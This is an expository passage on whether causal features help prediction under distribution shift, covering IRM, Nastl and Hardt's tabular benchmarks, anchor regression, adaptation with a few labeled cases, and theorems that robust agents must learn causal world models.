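| Share of high labels among large digits | 75% and 75% | 75% and 92% |
| Share of large digits among high labels | 75% and 92% | 75% and 75% |
| Share of large digits overall | 50% and 80% | 50% and 65% |

The digit is equally legitimate in both versions. IRM imposes the condition in the top row, so it would keep the digit if the label follows it but could discard it if the digit follows the label. The opposite is true of the condition in the middle row. The condition in the bottom row fails in both versions.

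Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, propose an alternative to IRM that uses a form of the middle condition, requiring the predictor's average output for each label to be the same in every environment. They prove that, in linear problems, a simplified version eliminates all spurious features if there are more environments than spurious features. This version also avoids the kind of failure that Kamath and colleagues found in IRMv1. But the analysis assumes that each label's frequency is the same in every environment, which excludes the shifts in the table.

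An algorithm cannot accept a feature just because it meets at least one of the conditions, since a spurious feature may also meet one. In Colored MNIST, about half the images are red in every environment, so color meets the bottom condition. CORAL and DANN, two methods in DomainBed that impose this condition, scored 57.6% and 58.3% on Colored MNIST, no better than ERM, even when their settings were chosen using the test environment.

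Someone therefore has to know whether the label or the digit came first, which Eric and Irma disputed. A similar choice arises for counterfactual invariance, Veitch and colleagues' requirement that a predictor's output stay the same when only the cue changes. Nobody can observe the same patient's X-ray both with and without a different hospital's token, so researchers look for a pattern that a counterfactually invariant predictor would produce in the data. Veitch and colleagues' theorem implies that this pattern depends on the causal graph.

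Comparing only examples with the same label suits diagnosis from an X-ray, but it can be wrong when the input causes the label. Suppose that readers mark a film review as helpful if it is well argued or if the film is famous. Half the reviews are well argued and half are about famous films, with no relation between the two. Among the helpful reviews, all those about obscure films are well argued, but only half of those about famous films are. A predictor that used only argument quality would give the two groups different scores, so a penalty for differences within a label would reduce its reliance on the right feature. The penalty should instead compare all reviews, helpful or not, because argument quality is unrelated to fame in the full set.

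Even dividing the data into environments requires causal knowledge. Peters and colleagues allow an analyst with only one dataset to split it by a variable that the label does not influence. An analyst could split the lung patients by year of birth, but not by how much they cough. With $\sigma^2 = 10$, patients with average exposure who cough more than average have a mean severity of about 2.4, and those who cough less have a mean of about −2.4. The relation between exposure and severity would then appear to differ between the groups, and the procedure would reject the true cause. To avoid this, the analyst has to know that the disease causes the cough.

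## Whether causal features predict better in new places

An analyst who knows exactly which features are causes may still not want to rely on them alone. A feature is stable if its relation to the label stays the same in every environment, and useful if it makes predictions more accurate. Direct causes give the best worst-case guarantee because they are stable, but a stable predictor can still be mediocre in every environment.

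*Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) illustrates this with an artificial yes-or-no label. Ten causes determine the label, except that a hidden factor reverses it 20% of the time. Another feature, the clue, reveals the hidden factor almost perfectly in the two training domains but is no better than chance in the new one. A further feature is an effect of the label and matches it 90% of the time in every domain. The table gives the share of wrong predictions.

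| Features used | First training domain | Second training domain | New domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ten causes | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| The ten causes and the clue | 1% | 4% | 49% |
| The effect of the label | 3% | 5% | 4% |

Adding the clue gives the lowest error in training and the highest in the new domain, as the argument for causal features implies. But the effect alone predicts far better than the ten causes everywhere, because the mechanism that produces it never changes. Whether causal features predict better in practice therefore depends on what other features the data contain and how much those features' links to the label change.

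### Sixteen tasks with real data

Nastl and Hardt tested whether causal features predict better in new domains, using 16 yes-or-no prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. The data came from sources such as the American census, health surveys and hospital records. Each task had a training domain and a new domain that differed in some natural way, such as region or level of education.

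They sorted each task's features by hand, using published research and advice from a medical practitioner. They called a feature causal only if it almost certainly influences the label and it is hard to argue that the label influences it. A wider set, the "arguably causal" features, also included features that plausibly influence the label and features that both influence the label and are influenced by it. For five tasks, they also identified anti-causal features.

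Their example is predicting whether a person has been diagnosed with diabetes. They counted education, former smoking, sex and marital status as causal. Obesity, diet, exercise and current smoking were only arguably causal, because people often change their habits after a diagnosis and insulin treatment can cause weight gain. High blood pressure, high cholesterol, heart disease and stroke were anti-causal, because diabetes makes them more likely. Health insurance was also anti-causal, because the cost of treatment encourages people to get it.

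The table shows how four of the tasks came out. The arguably causal features include the causal ones.

| Label to predict | What changes in the new domain | All features | Causal | Arguably causal | Anti-causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Region (New England) | 23 | 4 | 15 | 3 |
| Unemployment | Education (no high-school diploma) | 26 | 11 | 21 | 3 |
| Diabetes | Race | 25 | 4 | 17 | 6 |
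| Hypertension | Weight (overweight or obese) | 18 | 5 | 14 | 2 |

Nastl and Hardt trained several kinds of model on each set of features, including neural networks, methods designed to withstand distribution shift, and ensembles of decision trees, which often do best on tabular data. They tuned each model using only held-out data from the training domain. The main results come from about 42,000 trained models.

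In all 16 tasks, the models that used every feature had the highest accuracy in both the training domain and the new one, to within error bars. Models that used the arguably causal features came next, and models that used only the causal features came last. In 7 of the 16 tasks, the models limited to causal features did little more than predict the more common label for everyone.

The shift gap was significantly smaller with all features than with only the causal features in 7 tasks. The causal features had the smaller gap only in predicting hospital deaths, where the model gave every case the majority label.

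A stable relation to the label, the supposed strength of causal features, does not guarantee stable accuracy. Suppose that 90% of people in one region have a job and 80% in another. A model that always predicts "employed" is ten percentage points less accurate in the second region, even if people lose their jobs in the same way in both. A model that uses the number of weeks each person worked last year, which Nastl and Hardt classed as an effect of unemployment, can recognize most of the unemployed in both regions.

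In all five tasks that had anti-causal features, adding them to the causal or arguably causal features improved accuracy in the new domain. Nastl and Hardt found this astounding, because models that used only the anti-causal features did no better in the training domain than a constant answer. An invented example shows how both results can hold. Suppose 12% of people have diabetes and high blood pressure triples the odds. On its own, high blood pressure raises the risk to 29%, so the best yes-or-no answer is still "no" for everyone. For someone whose age and habits already imply a risk of 30%, it raises the risk to 56%, so the best answer becomes "yes".

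Eight tasks had enough training domains for algorithms that look for causal structure, including invariant risk minimization. These algorithms did not improve on ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features in any of the eight. Algorithms that try to discover the causes from data usually found none. Invariant causal prediction found causes in only one of the six tasks where Nastl and Hardt applied it. Another algorithm listed weeks worked as a cause of unemployment, which seems backwards.

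Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, give one reason such algorithms so often fail to beat ERM. A predictor that is best in every domain must be best in each training domain, so a method that gives up training accuracy for invariance can rule that predictor out. This explanation assumes that one predictor can be best in every domain, which is not true in the lung example because the best weight on coughing differs between hospitals.

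### Four replies

Nastl and Hardt write that their findings "don't contradict the theory" and that the theory's assumptions probably do not hold in data like these. Defenders of causal features can explain the result in several ways, but most of these explanations require them to concede something.

One is that the data leave out important causes. The worst-case guarantee requires all the direct causes. In the two tasks on intensive-care patients, Nastl and Hardt confidently called only 5 of the 7,491 features causal. The relationship between an outcome and only some of its causes can change between places, as in the earlier example where smokers' risk of lung disease depended on how many of them were miners. Suppose the records in that example also show who owns a miner's helmet. Helmets do not cause lung disease, but if every miner owns one and nobody else does, the risk in both regions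 is 30% for smokers with a helmet and 10% for smokers without one. Adding this non-causal feature makes the prediction more accurate and more stable.

This reply probably explains much of the result, but it does not help someone choosing features for a real system, whose data will also have gaps. The arguably causal features were meant to fill such gaps, and they still did no better than the full set. This comparison is not very informative for some tasks. For sepsis, 39 of the 40 features were arguably causal, so the two sets were almost the same.

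Nastl and Hardt acknowledge that they may also have sorted some features wrongly. To check whether this mattered, they removed each causal feature in turn, added each remaining feature in turn to the arguably causal set, and tried 500 random subsets of the features in every task. Almost none of these sets did significantly better than using all features. If 1% of all subsets had been better, a random sample of 500 would have included at least one of them more than 99% of the time. But 25 features have more than 33 million subsets, so the sample could easily have missed a single good combination. The checks make it unlikely that a few sorting mistakes explain the result, but someone who knew the true causal graph might still choose a better set.

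The exceptions all came from ASSISTments, a task in which the model predicts whether a student using an online learning program will answer a question correctly. The model was more accurate in the new domain when it was not given the skill the question tested, such as rounding. That skill almost certainly affects whether the student answers correctly, so the one feature worth dropping was causal. Nastl and Hardt could not explain this, but they note that social scientists rarely expect a causal effect to be the same everywhere. For example, smaller classes may have improved learning in Tennessee but did much less in California. If the effect of a skill on students' answers also varies, using that causal feature can make a model's predictions worse in a new place.

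A more serious objection is that too little changes between the domains in these benchmarks. Nastl and Hardt themselves observe that if the domains are positive reweightings of one another, the most accurate possible classifier in one is also the most accurate in the others. For example, two regions might have the same kinds of people in different proportions. If 70% of people with a given education, age and occupation have a high income in both regions, "high income" is the best guess for them in both, regardless of how many live in each. Discarding features would then not help a model that is already close to the best classifier in one region.

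For this to hold in general, the weights must depend only on the features. If a smaller share of patients with the same X-ray are sick at a new hospital, the right prediction for that X-ray can change. Adding features often makes the assumption more plausible, since two people who match on 25 features are more alike than two who match on four. But a feature such as a hospital's metal token makes it less plausible, because the token's meaning depends on the hospital.

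Models that used only anti-causal features did extremely badly in the new domain in two of the five tasks, yet adding those features to the others still helped. The benchmarks therefore contain real shifts, but perhaps not the large ones that causal features are meant to handle. Nastl and Hardt think causal methods could help predict deaths from pneumonia outside hospital, as in the asthma case, and hospital deaths after a change in the system that stores patients' records.

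### A gain on census data

*CAFE* (Malarkkan, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports more favorable results on American census data, which also supplied four of Nastl and Hardt's tasks. It describes a program that builds new features by combining existing ones, for example multiplying two together. The program first estimates a causal graph from the data and divides the features into direct causes, indirect causes and all others. It then searches for useful combinations, with a bonus for those that draw on causes.

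They compared it with the original features and with GRFG, an earlier program that searches without a causal graph. The table gives F1 scores, which account for both missed cases and false alarms and have a maximum of 1. Each cell shows the score for the training domain, then the score for the new one.

| Task and shift | Original features | GRFG | With causal graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Ohio | 0.81, 0.69 | 0.81, 0.63 | 0.80, 0.74 |
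| Employment, California to Texas | 0.81, 0.67 | 0.75, 0.39 | 0.80, 0.76 |
| Income, 2014 to 2018 | 0.69, 0.60 | 0.76, 0.37 | 0.79, 0.72 |

The gains in the new domains are large, but they do not overturn Nastl and Hardt's finding, because the causal graph only guides the program's search and does not restrict it to causal features. Effects of the label fall into the group of "others", which receive a smaller bonus but remain available.

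It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the graph, since GRFG differs from the new program in other ways. Malarkkan and colleagues tested the graph's contribution by replacing its groups with random ones of the same size. Causal groups scored 5–12% higher than random groups, while groups based on correlation scored 2–6% higher. But they report this comparison for their general benchmarks, not for the three shifts in the table. The result makes a reasonable case for using causal knowledge as a hint, which is different from discarding everything that is not a cause.

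### Shifts of limited size

The remaining reply is that the shifts were too mild. The worst-case guarantee covers changes of any size, but differences between real hospitals are rarely extreme. Nastl and Hardt's simulations support this reply, since causal features became the best choice only once the shift was strong.

Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, turned this observation into a method that protects against shifts up to a chosen size. Their main example has one feature $X$, a label $Y$ and a hidden variable $H$ that influences both:

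$$X \leftarrow A + H + \varepsilon_X, \qquad Y \leftarrow X + 2H + \varepsilon_Y$$

For example, $X$ could be the dose of a drug, $Y$ heart rate and $H$ the severity of an illness. Both the drug and the illness raise the heart rate, and doctors give sicker patients more of the drug. The anchor, $A$, is a variable that marks the environment, and none of the other variables influence it. It is $+1$ at a hospital that prescribes generously and $-1$ at one that prescribes sparingly. $H$ and the two noise terms each have a variance of 1.

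One extra unit of the drug raises the heart rate by 1, so the causal coefficient is 1. ERM gives a coefficient of 1.67, because a higher dose is also a sign of a sicker patient. That extra information is valuable as long as doses keep the same relation to severity. If a new hospital gives every patient $t$ more units, a predictor with coefficient $b$ will mistake some of the increase for illness. Its mean squared error is

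$$(b-1)^2(t^2+1) + (3-b)^2 + 1.$$

The causal coefficient makes the first term zero, so its error is 5 for a shift of any size. ERM's error is about 3.2 when $t = 0$ but grows with $t^2$.

Anchor regression adds a penalty to the usual sum of squared errors:

$$\min_b \sum_e \Big[ \sum_{i \in e} r_i^2 + (\gamma - 1)\, n_e\, \bar r_e^{\,2} \Big], \qquad r_i = y_i - b x_i$$

Here $n_e$ is the number of cases in environment $e$, and $\bar r_e$ is the average signed error there, so overestimates and underestimates can cancel. The penalty grows if predictions are too high on average at one hospital and too low at another. Setting $\gamma = 1$ gives ERM, and in this example a very large $\gamma$ gives the causal coefficient. For values in between, the solution is $b = (\gamma+4)/(\gamma+2)$, which is about 1.29 for $\gamma = 5$.

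Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that, in linear models, this predictor has the lowest possible worst-case error over shifts up to $\sqrt{\gamma}$ times as large as those in training, in the same directions. With $\gamma = 5$, that covers shifts in dose of up to about 2.24 units. The formula above gives these errors:

| Extra dose at the new hospital | ERM | Anchor regression, $\gamma = 5$ | Causal coefficient |
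|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 3.7 | 4.1 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 4.3 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 7.2 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 14.3 | 6.1 | 5.0 |

ERM is best for shifts below about 1.5, anchor regression between 1.5 and 3.5, and the causal coefficient above that. Someone still has to choose $\gamma$ without being able to tell from the training data how different the next hospital will be.

It also matters which variable shifts. Suppose the new hospital has the usual prescribing habits but sicker patients, so that $H$ rises by 2 for everyone. The causal coefficient then has an error of 21, compared with about 10.3 for ERM, because the causal predictor ignores dose as a sign of severity. Rothenhäusler and colleagues show that when a hidden confounder shifts, the causal coefficient can do worse than ERM at every size of shift. The worst-case guarantee does not cover this case because it assumes that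 nothing outside the features changes how the label comes about.

A strong penalty does not always lead to the causal coefficients either. *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (2026) gives an example with two features and two environments. Making the average errors match imposes only one condition, which cannot determine two coefficients, so anchor regression gives the wrong ones however large $\gamma$ is. The paper's proposed method comes closer to the causal coefficients.

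Anchor regression has done well on real medical data. In *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025) used records of 400,000 intensive-care patients from nine databases in the United States, Europe and China to predict circulatory failure up to 8 hours ahead, acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead, and the blood levels of two substances related to these conditions. They also developed a version of the method based on decision trees, but the theoretical guarantee does not extend to it.

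The databases differed in equipment, treatment policies and types of patient. For most of the study, Londschien and colleagues used the three they expected to differ most, including one from a Chinese children's hospital, only for testing. The penalty improved predictions at new hospitals, and it helped most at the least similar ones, as the theory suggests. The models kept all the features the researchers had selected for each task, including treatments that doctors give in response to a patient's condition. The penalty only limited how the models used those features.

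### Learning from a few patients at the new hospital

The discussion so far has assumed that the new environment supplies no labeled data. In practice, a hospital can often test a system on some of its own patients first. In *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) study how much causal knowledge adds when some labeled data is available.

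Their example is a simplified graph of skin cancer with two causes, such as exposure to the sun, and two symptoms. The two populations of patients have different skin tones, which changes how the first symptom appears. The second symptom may or may not appear in the same way in both. In the numerical version, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are the causes, $X_3$ and $X_4$ are the symptoms, and each $U$ is independent noise with variance 1:

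$$Y = X_1 + X_2 + U_Y, \qquad X_3 = Y + U_3, \qquad X_4 = Y + U_4$$

In the new population, both causes and the first symptom are higher by $t$ than these relations would give in the old one. The second symptom keeps its relation to the disease. Predictors trained on plentiful data from the old population then have these mean squared errors in the new one:

| Size of shift $t$ | All four features | Both causes and the stable symptom | Both causes | First cause only |
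|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 1 | 6 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 0.50 | 1 | 11 |

Using all four features is best until $t$ reaches about 1.22. Beyond that, dropping only the symptom that shifted is best. The two causes alone are never the best choice, although they are perfectly stable.

The last column shows that knowing only some of the causes can be risky. If the training data came from two populations that differed only in the first cause, invariant causal prediction would correctly return only that cause. A predictor that uses that cause alone does worse at every size of shift than one that uses all the features, because it can't account for the change in the second cause.

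A doctor who knows the graph, but not whether the second symptom shifts, can narrow the choice to a few candidate sets of features. Labeled patients from the new population can then show which candidate does best. Kostin and colleagues prove that, in linear regression, how many patients this takes depends mainly on $\Delta$, the difference in error between the candidates in the new population. For two candidates, constants aside,

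$$n \approx \frac{1}{\Delta}.$$

Choosing between two candidates takes on the order of 10 patients if their errors differ by 0.1, and on the order of $1/0.01 = 100$ if they differ by 0.01. This number grows only logarithmically with the number of candidates.

The result assumes plenty of data from the old population and that the best candidate is close to the best possible predictor. It also requires a minimum number of patients that grows with the number of features. The procedure has to compare the candidates carefully, because picking the one with the lowest error on the new patients can take on the order of $1/\Delta^2$ patients, or 10,000 for a difference of 0.01.

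The number of patients needed could fall substantially. Learning a predictor from scratch in the new population takes on the order of $d/\epsilon$ patients, where $d$ is the number of features and $\epsilon$ is the acceptable excess error. For 20 features and an excess error of 0.01, that is about 2,000 patients.

Kostin and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do fundamentally better. With far fewer than $1/\Delta$ patients, any method risks an excess error of the order of $\Delta$, even if one of its candidates is perfect. This matters less when $\Delta$ is small, because choosing the wrong candidate adds only $\Delta$ to the error. Causal knowledge is therefore most useful after a large shift, which makes bad candidates so much worse than good ones that data from a few patients can rule them out.

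Causal knowledge may also be missing before the choice of features begins. On data about the activity of ten genes, with many hidden influences, invariance tests accepted no set of features. Kostin and colleagues therefore had to give their procedure all 512 subsets of the nine genes used as predictors, which amounts to having no causal knowledge.

Londschien and colleagues also found that the best approach in intensive care depended on how much local data a hospital had. A hospital with very few labeled patients did best with a model trained elsewhere, and one with more did best by refitting that model to its own patients. Once a hospital had enough data, training only on its own patients worked best, and adding records from other hospitals did not help.

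## The theorem that robust agents must have learned a causal model

An AI system can learn causal knowledge itself rather than get it from the people who choose its features. Richens and Everitt proved that an agent able to adapt to enough shifts must have learned a causal model. The proof holds regardless of the agent's internal workings or how it was trained.

Earlier theory had established what causal knowledge people need to transfer predictions to a new environment if they express all their assumptions as causal graphs. But neural networks can exploit many other regularities, which might have been enough for good decisions without that causal knowledge. Richens and Everitt therefore assumed only that the agent's decisions are good, and nothing about how it reaches them.

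### Decisions, shifts and regret

The theorem is about an agent that makes a single decision. In a talk on the paper, Richens and Everitt use the example of a medical assistant trained on records of symptoms, treatments and diseases. Its decision $D$ is a diagnosis. The utility $U$ measures how well the decision turned out, say 1 for a correct diagnosis and 0 for a wrong one. The other variables, $C$, describe the patients and include every common cause, whether or not the agent can observe it. A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing a decision from what the agent observes.

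In the training records, people take painkillers when they feel ill, so painkiller use is a sign of disease. A new user takes them every day because a doctor prescribed them for recurring headaches. The prescription is an intervention on painkiller use, so the assistant has to stop treating this user's painkillers as a sign of a new disease.

The theorem uses local interventions, which change a variable's value by a fixed rule that ignores all other variables. Such a rule can set the variable to a single value, swap "yes" and "no", or add one degree to every temperature. Richens and Everitt chose local interventions because people can specify them without knowing the causal graph. An intervention that made one variable depend on another could create a loop if the first already influenced the second.

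A mixture of interventions applies one of several interventions at random, with fixed probabilities. For example, a drug that cures 30% of patients sets the disease to "absent" with probability 0.3 and changes nothing with probability 0.7.

The agent receives a description of the shift $\sigma$ and chooses a policy $\pi_\sigma$ without any retraining. Its regret is how much worse it does than the best policy $\pi^*_\sigma$ that uses the same observations:

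$$\delta_\sigma = \mathbb{E}[U \mid \pi^*_\sigma, \sigma] - \mathbb{E}[U \mid \pi_\sigma, \sigma]$$

If the best possible assistant would diagnose 80% of patients correctly after the shift and this one diagnoses 75%, its regret is 0.05. An agent can therefore have low regret and still be wrong often, if the best possible agent would also be wrong often.

### The three results

An optimal agent's decisions under every shift contain enough information to work out the causal model of everything that influences the utility. A nearly optimal agent's decisions contain enough to work out an approximate version. Conversely, anyone who has the causal model can compute good decisions for every shift.

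More exactly, let $\Sigma$ be the set of all mixtures of local interventions on $C$, including changes that hide some of the agent's inputs.

1. For almost all decision tasks, the optimal policies $\pi^*_\sigma$ for all $\sigma$ in $\Sigma$ determine the causal graph $G$ and the joint distribution $P$ of all variables upstream of the utility.
2. If the policies only have regret of at most $\delta$ under every $\sigma$ in $\Sigma$, they determine an approximate model $P'$ with $|P'(v_i \mid pa_i) - P(v_i \mid pa_i)| \le \gamma(\delta)$, where $pa_i$ are the values of the direct causes of $v_i$. The bound $\gamma(\delta)$ is zero when $\delta$ is zero and grows linearly while $\delta$ is small.
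3. Conversely, the exact causal model is enough to find optimal policies. A model whose probabilities are off by at most a small $\epsilon$ is enough to find policies whose regret grows linearly in $\epsilon$.

The first two results need two further conditions. The decision must not influence any variable that affects the utility. There must also be no single policy that is best for every distribution of $C$, because an agent could use such a policy to cope with every shift without learning anything.

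The words "almost all" exclude tasks whose parameters have exactly the values needed to keep some upstream variable from ever affecting the average utility. For example, one variable might change only the spread of another, while the best decision depends only on that second variable's average. Parameters drawn at random from a smooth distribution would produce such a task with probability zero.

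### Reading the world from an agent's choices

The proof gives a procedure for extracting the model. The probabilities in the example below come from Ceriscioli and Mohan's *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*, but the medical story is invented.

Suppose physical inactivity causes an illness that 30% of active people and 90% of inactive people have. An agent has to guess "ill" or "healthy" for a person it knows nothing about, and it scores 1 if the guess is right. An observer knows the scoring rule but none of the percentages, and can describe any shift to the agent and see what it guesses.

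The observer begins with two interventions. If everyone becomes active, 70% of people are healthy, so an optimal agent guesses "healthy". If everyone becomes ill, it guesses "ill". The observer then describes mixtures, in which a share $q$ of people undergo the first intervention and the rest undergo the second. The chances of being right are

$$\text{"healthy"}: \; 0.7q, \qquad \text{"ill"}: \; 0.3q + (1-q) = 1 - 0.7q.$$

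These are equal when $q = 1/(2 \times 0.7) = 5/7$, so as the observer raises $q$ from 0 to 1, the agent's guess changes from "ill" to "healthy" at about 71%. The observer does not know the 0.7 but can calculate it from the point where the guess changes. If a share $p$ of people are healthy when everyone is active, the guess changes at $q = 1/(2p)$, so a change at 5/7 means that $p$ is 0.7.

Next, the observer mixes a population in which everyone becomes inactive with one in which everyone becomes healthy. The guess changes when the inactive population makes up 5/9 of the mixture, which means that 90% of that population is ill. Since changing people's activity changes how many are ill, inactivity must influence the illness.

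Finally, the observer leaves activity unchanged and mixes the original population with the all-healthy one. The agent's guess changes when the original population makes up 5/6 of the mixture, so 60% of the original population are ill. That is halfway between 30% and 90%, so half the population must be inactive. The agent never observed anyone's activity or reported anything about it, but the observer can work out from its guesses how common inactivity is and how it affects illness.

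The general proof works backwards from the utility in the same way. It first recovers the probabilities of the variables that directly affect the utility, then uses them to recover the probabilities of those variables' causes, and so on upstream. There is an arrow from one variable to another if changing the first, with all the others held fixed, changes the second.

An observer can recover the causal model less precisely from an imperfect agent. With regret of up to 0.05, the agent in the example may change its guess anywhere between $q = 0.68$ and $q = 0.75$, because the wrong guess adds little regret there. The observer could then only narrow the share of active people who are healthy to between 67% and 74%. Doubling the regret roughly doubles this range. The observer can't detect effects too small to show up within such a range, so the recovered graph may lack some weak arrows, but it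 never contains false ones.

Richens and Everitt tried the procedure on 1,000 randomly generated tasks, each with two hidden yes-or-no variables. They allowed the simulated agent a regret of up to 30% of the difference in utility between its two decisions. The procedure still found the right causal structure in about 90% of the tasks, compared with 50% for guessing.

### A hidden problem of causal discovery

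The theorem limits what anyone can learn from a single training distribution. Suppose the illness in the example makes people inactive, instead of the other way round. The records could look the same, with 30% of active people ill, 90% of inactive people ill, and half the population inactive. But a program that changes how active people are would have different effects in the two cases.

| | Inactivity causes the illness | The illness causes inactivity |
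|---|---|---|
| Share ill in the training records | 60% | 60% |
| Share ill after everyone becomes active | 30% | 60% |
| Best guess after everyone becomes active | Healthy | Ill |

To guess correctly after the program in both worlds, an agent must be able to tell them apart, but the training records give it no way to do so. Richens and Everitt conclude that adapting to shifts in features and labels implicitly requires solving a causal discovery problem. If the training data cannot determine the direction of causation, no learning algorithm can guarantee low regret under all these shifts without further assumptions, for instance about the form of the mechanisms.

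Unlabeled data from the new environment can help. Suppose a treatment cures everyone, and the agent gets records of people's activity but not their health. Inactivity falls from 50% to 12.5% if the illness was causing it, and stays at 50% if not.

Richens and Everitt apply the theorem to a doctor who sorts patients by risk and moves to a new ward, where all the patients have received a certain treatment. The treatment cures some diseases and causes some side effects, with varying success. The doctor knows about the treatment but cannot relearn the job by making random decisions and seeing who gets worse. To keep making good decisions after any such move, the doctor must know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases and symptoms affect one another. A medical AI system that did as well would have to have similar knowledge, and the better it performed, the more accurate that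 knowledge would have to be.

### How many shifts the agent must withstand

The theorem requires low regret under every mixture of local interventions on every variable, including hidden ones, whereas a real doctor moves between a few wards. A yes-or-no variable has four local interventions: leave it alone, reverse it, set it to "yes" or set it to "no". Ten such variables have about a million combinations of interventions, before counting mixtures. Nobody has shown that any practical system is this robust.

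An agent without an accurate causal model must do badly under some shift, but that shift may never occur. This is the most important limit on what the theorem contributes to the dispute. If nobody ever starts an exercise program, a model that predicts illness from inactivity will predict just as well with the direction of influence wrong. The theorem is therefore compatible with Nastl and Hardt's finding that models using all the features did best after the shifts in their data.

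Richens and Everitt expect that agents robust to fewer shifts must still have learned some causal knowledge, though less than the full model. This is plausible, and the example supports it, because an agent must know what activity does to cope with changes in it. But their theorems do not establish how much causal knowledge a given amount of robustness requires, which a hospital would need to know.

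The second and third results show that choosing well after every intervention is equivalent to knowing the effect of every intervention. One could object that the premise therefore already contains the conclusion, but the equivalence is still informative. The agent reveals only one decision, for only one utility, and it was not obvious that this would be enough to determine how hidden variables affect one another.

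### Shifts that nobody announces

Richens and Everitt are right that any knowledge needed for announced shifts is also needed for unannounced ones, since an agent could always ignore the announcement. But for unannounced shifts, the theorem's premise of low regret under every shift may be impossible to meet. An agent that knows nothing about the person or the shift has to make the same guess every time. If it always guesses "healthy", it scores 0 in a population where everyone is ill, while guessing "ill" would score 1. No such agent can meet the premise, even with a causal model.

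Deployed AI systems often have to work out from their observations what has changed. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) describes a way to do this when designers supply a causal model. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard model of an agent that acts step by step and sees only part of the situation.) The method treats each possible shift as an intervention and tracks how likely each one is, along with the likely state of the world. The resulting problem keeps the mathematical structure that standard planning methods rely on. This is evidence that a causal model is useful, but because the method starts with one, it can't show whether an agent needs one.

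### Decisions that change the world

Richens and Everitt's proof does not cover agents whose decisions influence the variables that later determine their utility, such as a robot whose movements change where things are. It applies to tasks like diagnosis, because a diagnosis does not change the disease. Richens and Everitt expected the result to extend to agents like the robot, and Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) proved this in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*.

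In the earlier workshop paper, Ceriscioli and Mohan give the example of an agent that controls a lawn sprinkler. The agent knows the month, which affects the chance of rain. Rain and the sprinkler both wet the grass. The agent gains utility from wet grass but loses some for using water, so its decision affects utility directly through the water used and indirectly through the grass.

The proof again finds the mixture at which the best decision changes, but it requires more prior knowledge. In Ceriscioli and Mohan's workshop version, whoever extracts the model must already know what the decision directly affects, how those things respond, and the arrows among the variables immediately around the decision. In the sprinkler example, those are all the arrows in the graph, so only probabilities remain to be recovered, such as the chance of rain in each month. Larger problems leave more to discover.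 The workshop version also requires optimal policies, and Ceriscioli and Mohan were still working on extending it to agents with some regret.

They also show that one robust agent can be enough to recover the causal model of a world shared by several agents. Anyone who has the model can compute the best policies for the other agents. The method extends to agents that act repeatedly, as long as the rules of the world stay the same or the extraction accounts for the changes. On a farm, for instance, irrigation makes the soil wetter in the dry season but hardly affects it in the rainy season, so a model extracted from two rainy days would miss the dry-season effect.

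### Selection and new variables

Richens and Everitt leave out three kinds of shift that are not interventions on the existing variables: changes to which cases enter the data, new variables, and changes to the utility.

This exclusion affects the claim that a causal model is enough, but not the claim that one is necessary. An agent that copes with all the local interventions must have learned the model, whatever other shifts it also faces. In the earlier example, a curator prefers pictures of cows in pastures and camels in deserts, although species and landscape are unrelated in the world. A model of the animals and landscapes alone could be exactly right and still give the wrong frequency of pastures among the curator's cow pictures. It would also need to represent how the curator chooses pictures, with a variable for whether a picture enters the dataset.

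### Agents that can reach many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, asked a related question about agents that pursue many goals in an unchanging world. Here a world model is a set of estimates of $P_{ss'}(a)$, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The agent must be able to reach goals made up of as many as $n$ steps in sequence. For each goal, its chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. Its choices then determine every transition probability with an error of at most

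$$\sqrt{\frac{2P_{ss'}(a)\,(1-P_{ss'}(a))}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For a transition that happens 30% of the time and an agent with $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most about 7 percentage points when $n = 100$ and about 2 points when $n = 1{,}000$.

The proof again relies on finding the point at which a choice changes. Imagine a robot pushing a door that opens on 30% of tries. The robot can commit to the door opening at most $k$ times in 100 tries, or to it opening more than $k$ times. A competent robot chooses "more" when $k$ is 20 and "at most" when $k$ is 40, and it switches when $k$ is close to 30.

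Agents that optimize only for the next step do not need a world model. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can be optimal even if its choices reveal nothing about the transition probabilities. They also trained agents in a small artificial world with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents violated the theorem's assumption by failing completely at some goals, but the world models extracted from them were still accurate on average if the agents did well on most long goals.

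However, an AI system that performs many tasks well may have an accurate world model and still lack the causal knowledge it needs to adapt to certain changes in its environment. Suppose that each state consists of two variables, $X$ and $Y$, and that $X$ influences $Y$ within the same time step. The transition probabilities are almost always also compatible with $Y$ influencing $X$. An agent can therefore plan perfectly for every goal without knowing which variable influences the other, until someone intervenes on one of them. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more causal knowledge than reaching new goals in a familiar one.

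Two papers from 2026 relax the assumptions about goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and see only part of the world. An agent that randomizes must still learn about its world, although the model that an observer can extract is less accurate. Cifuentes also proves the result for agents that can reach far fewer goals.

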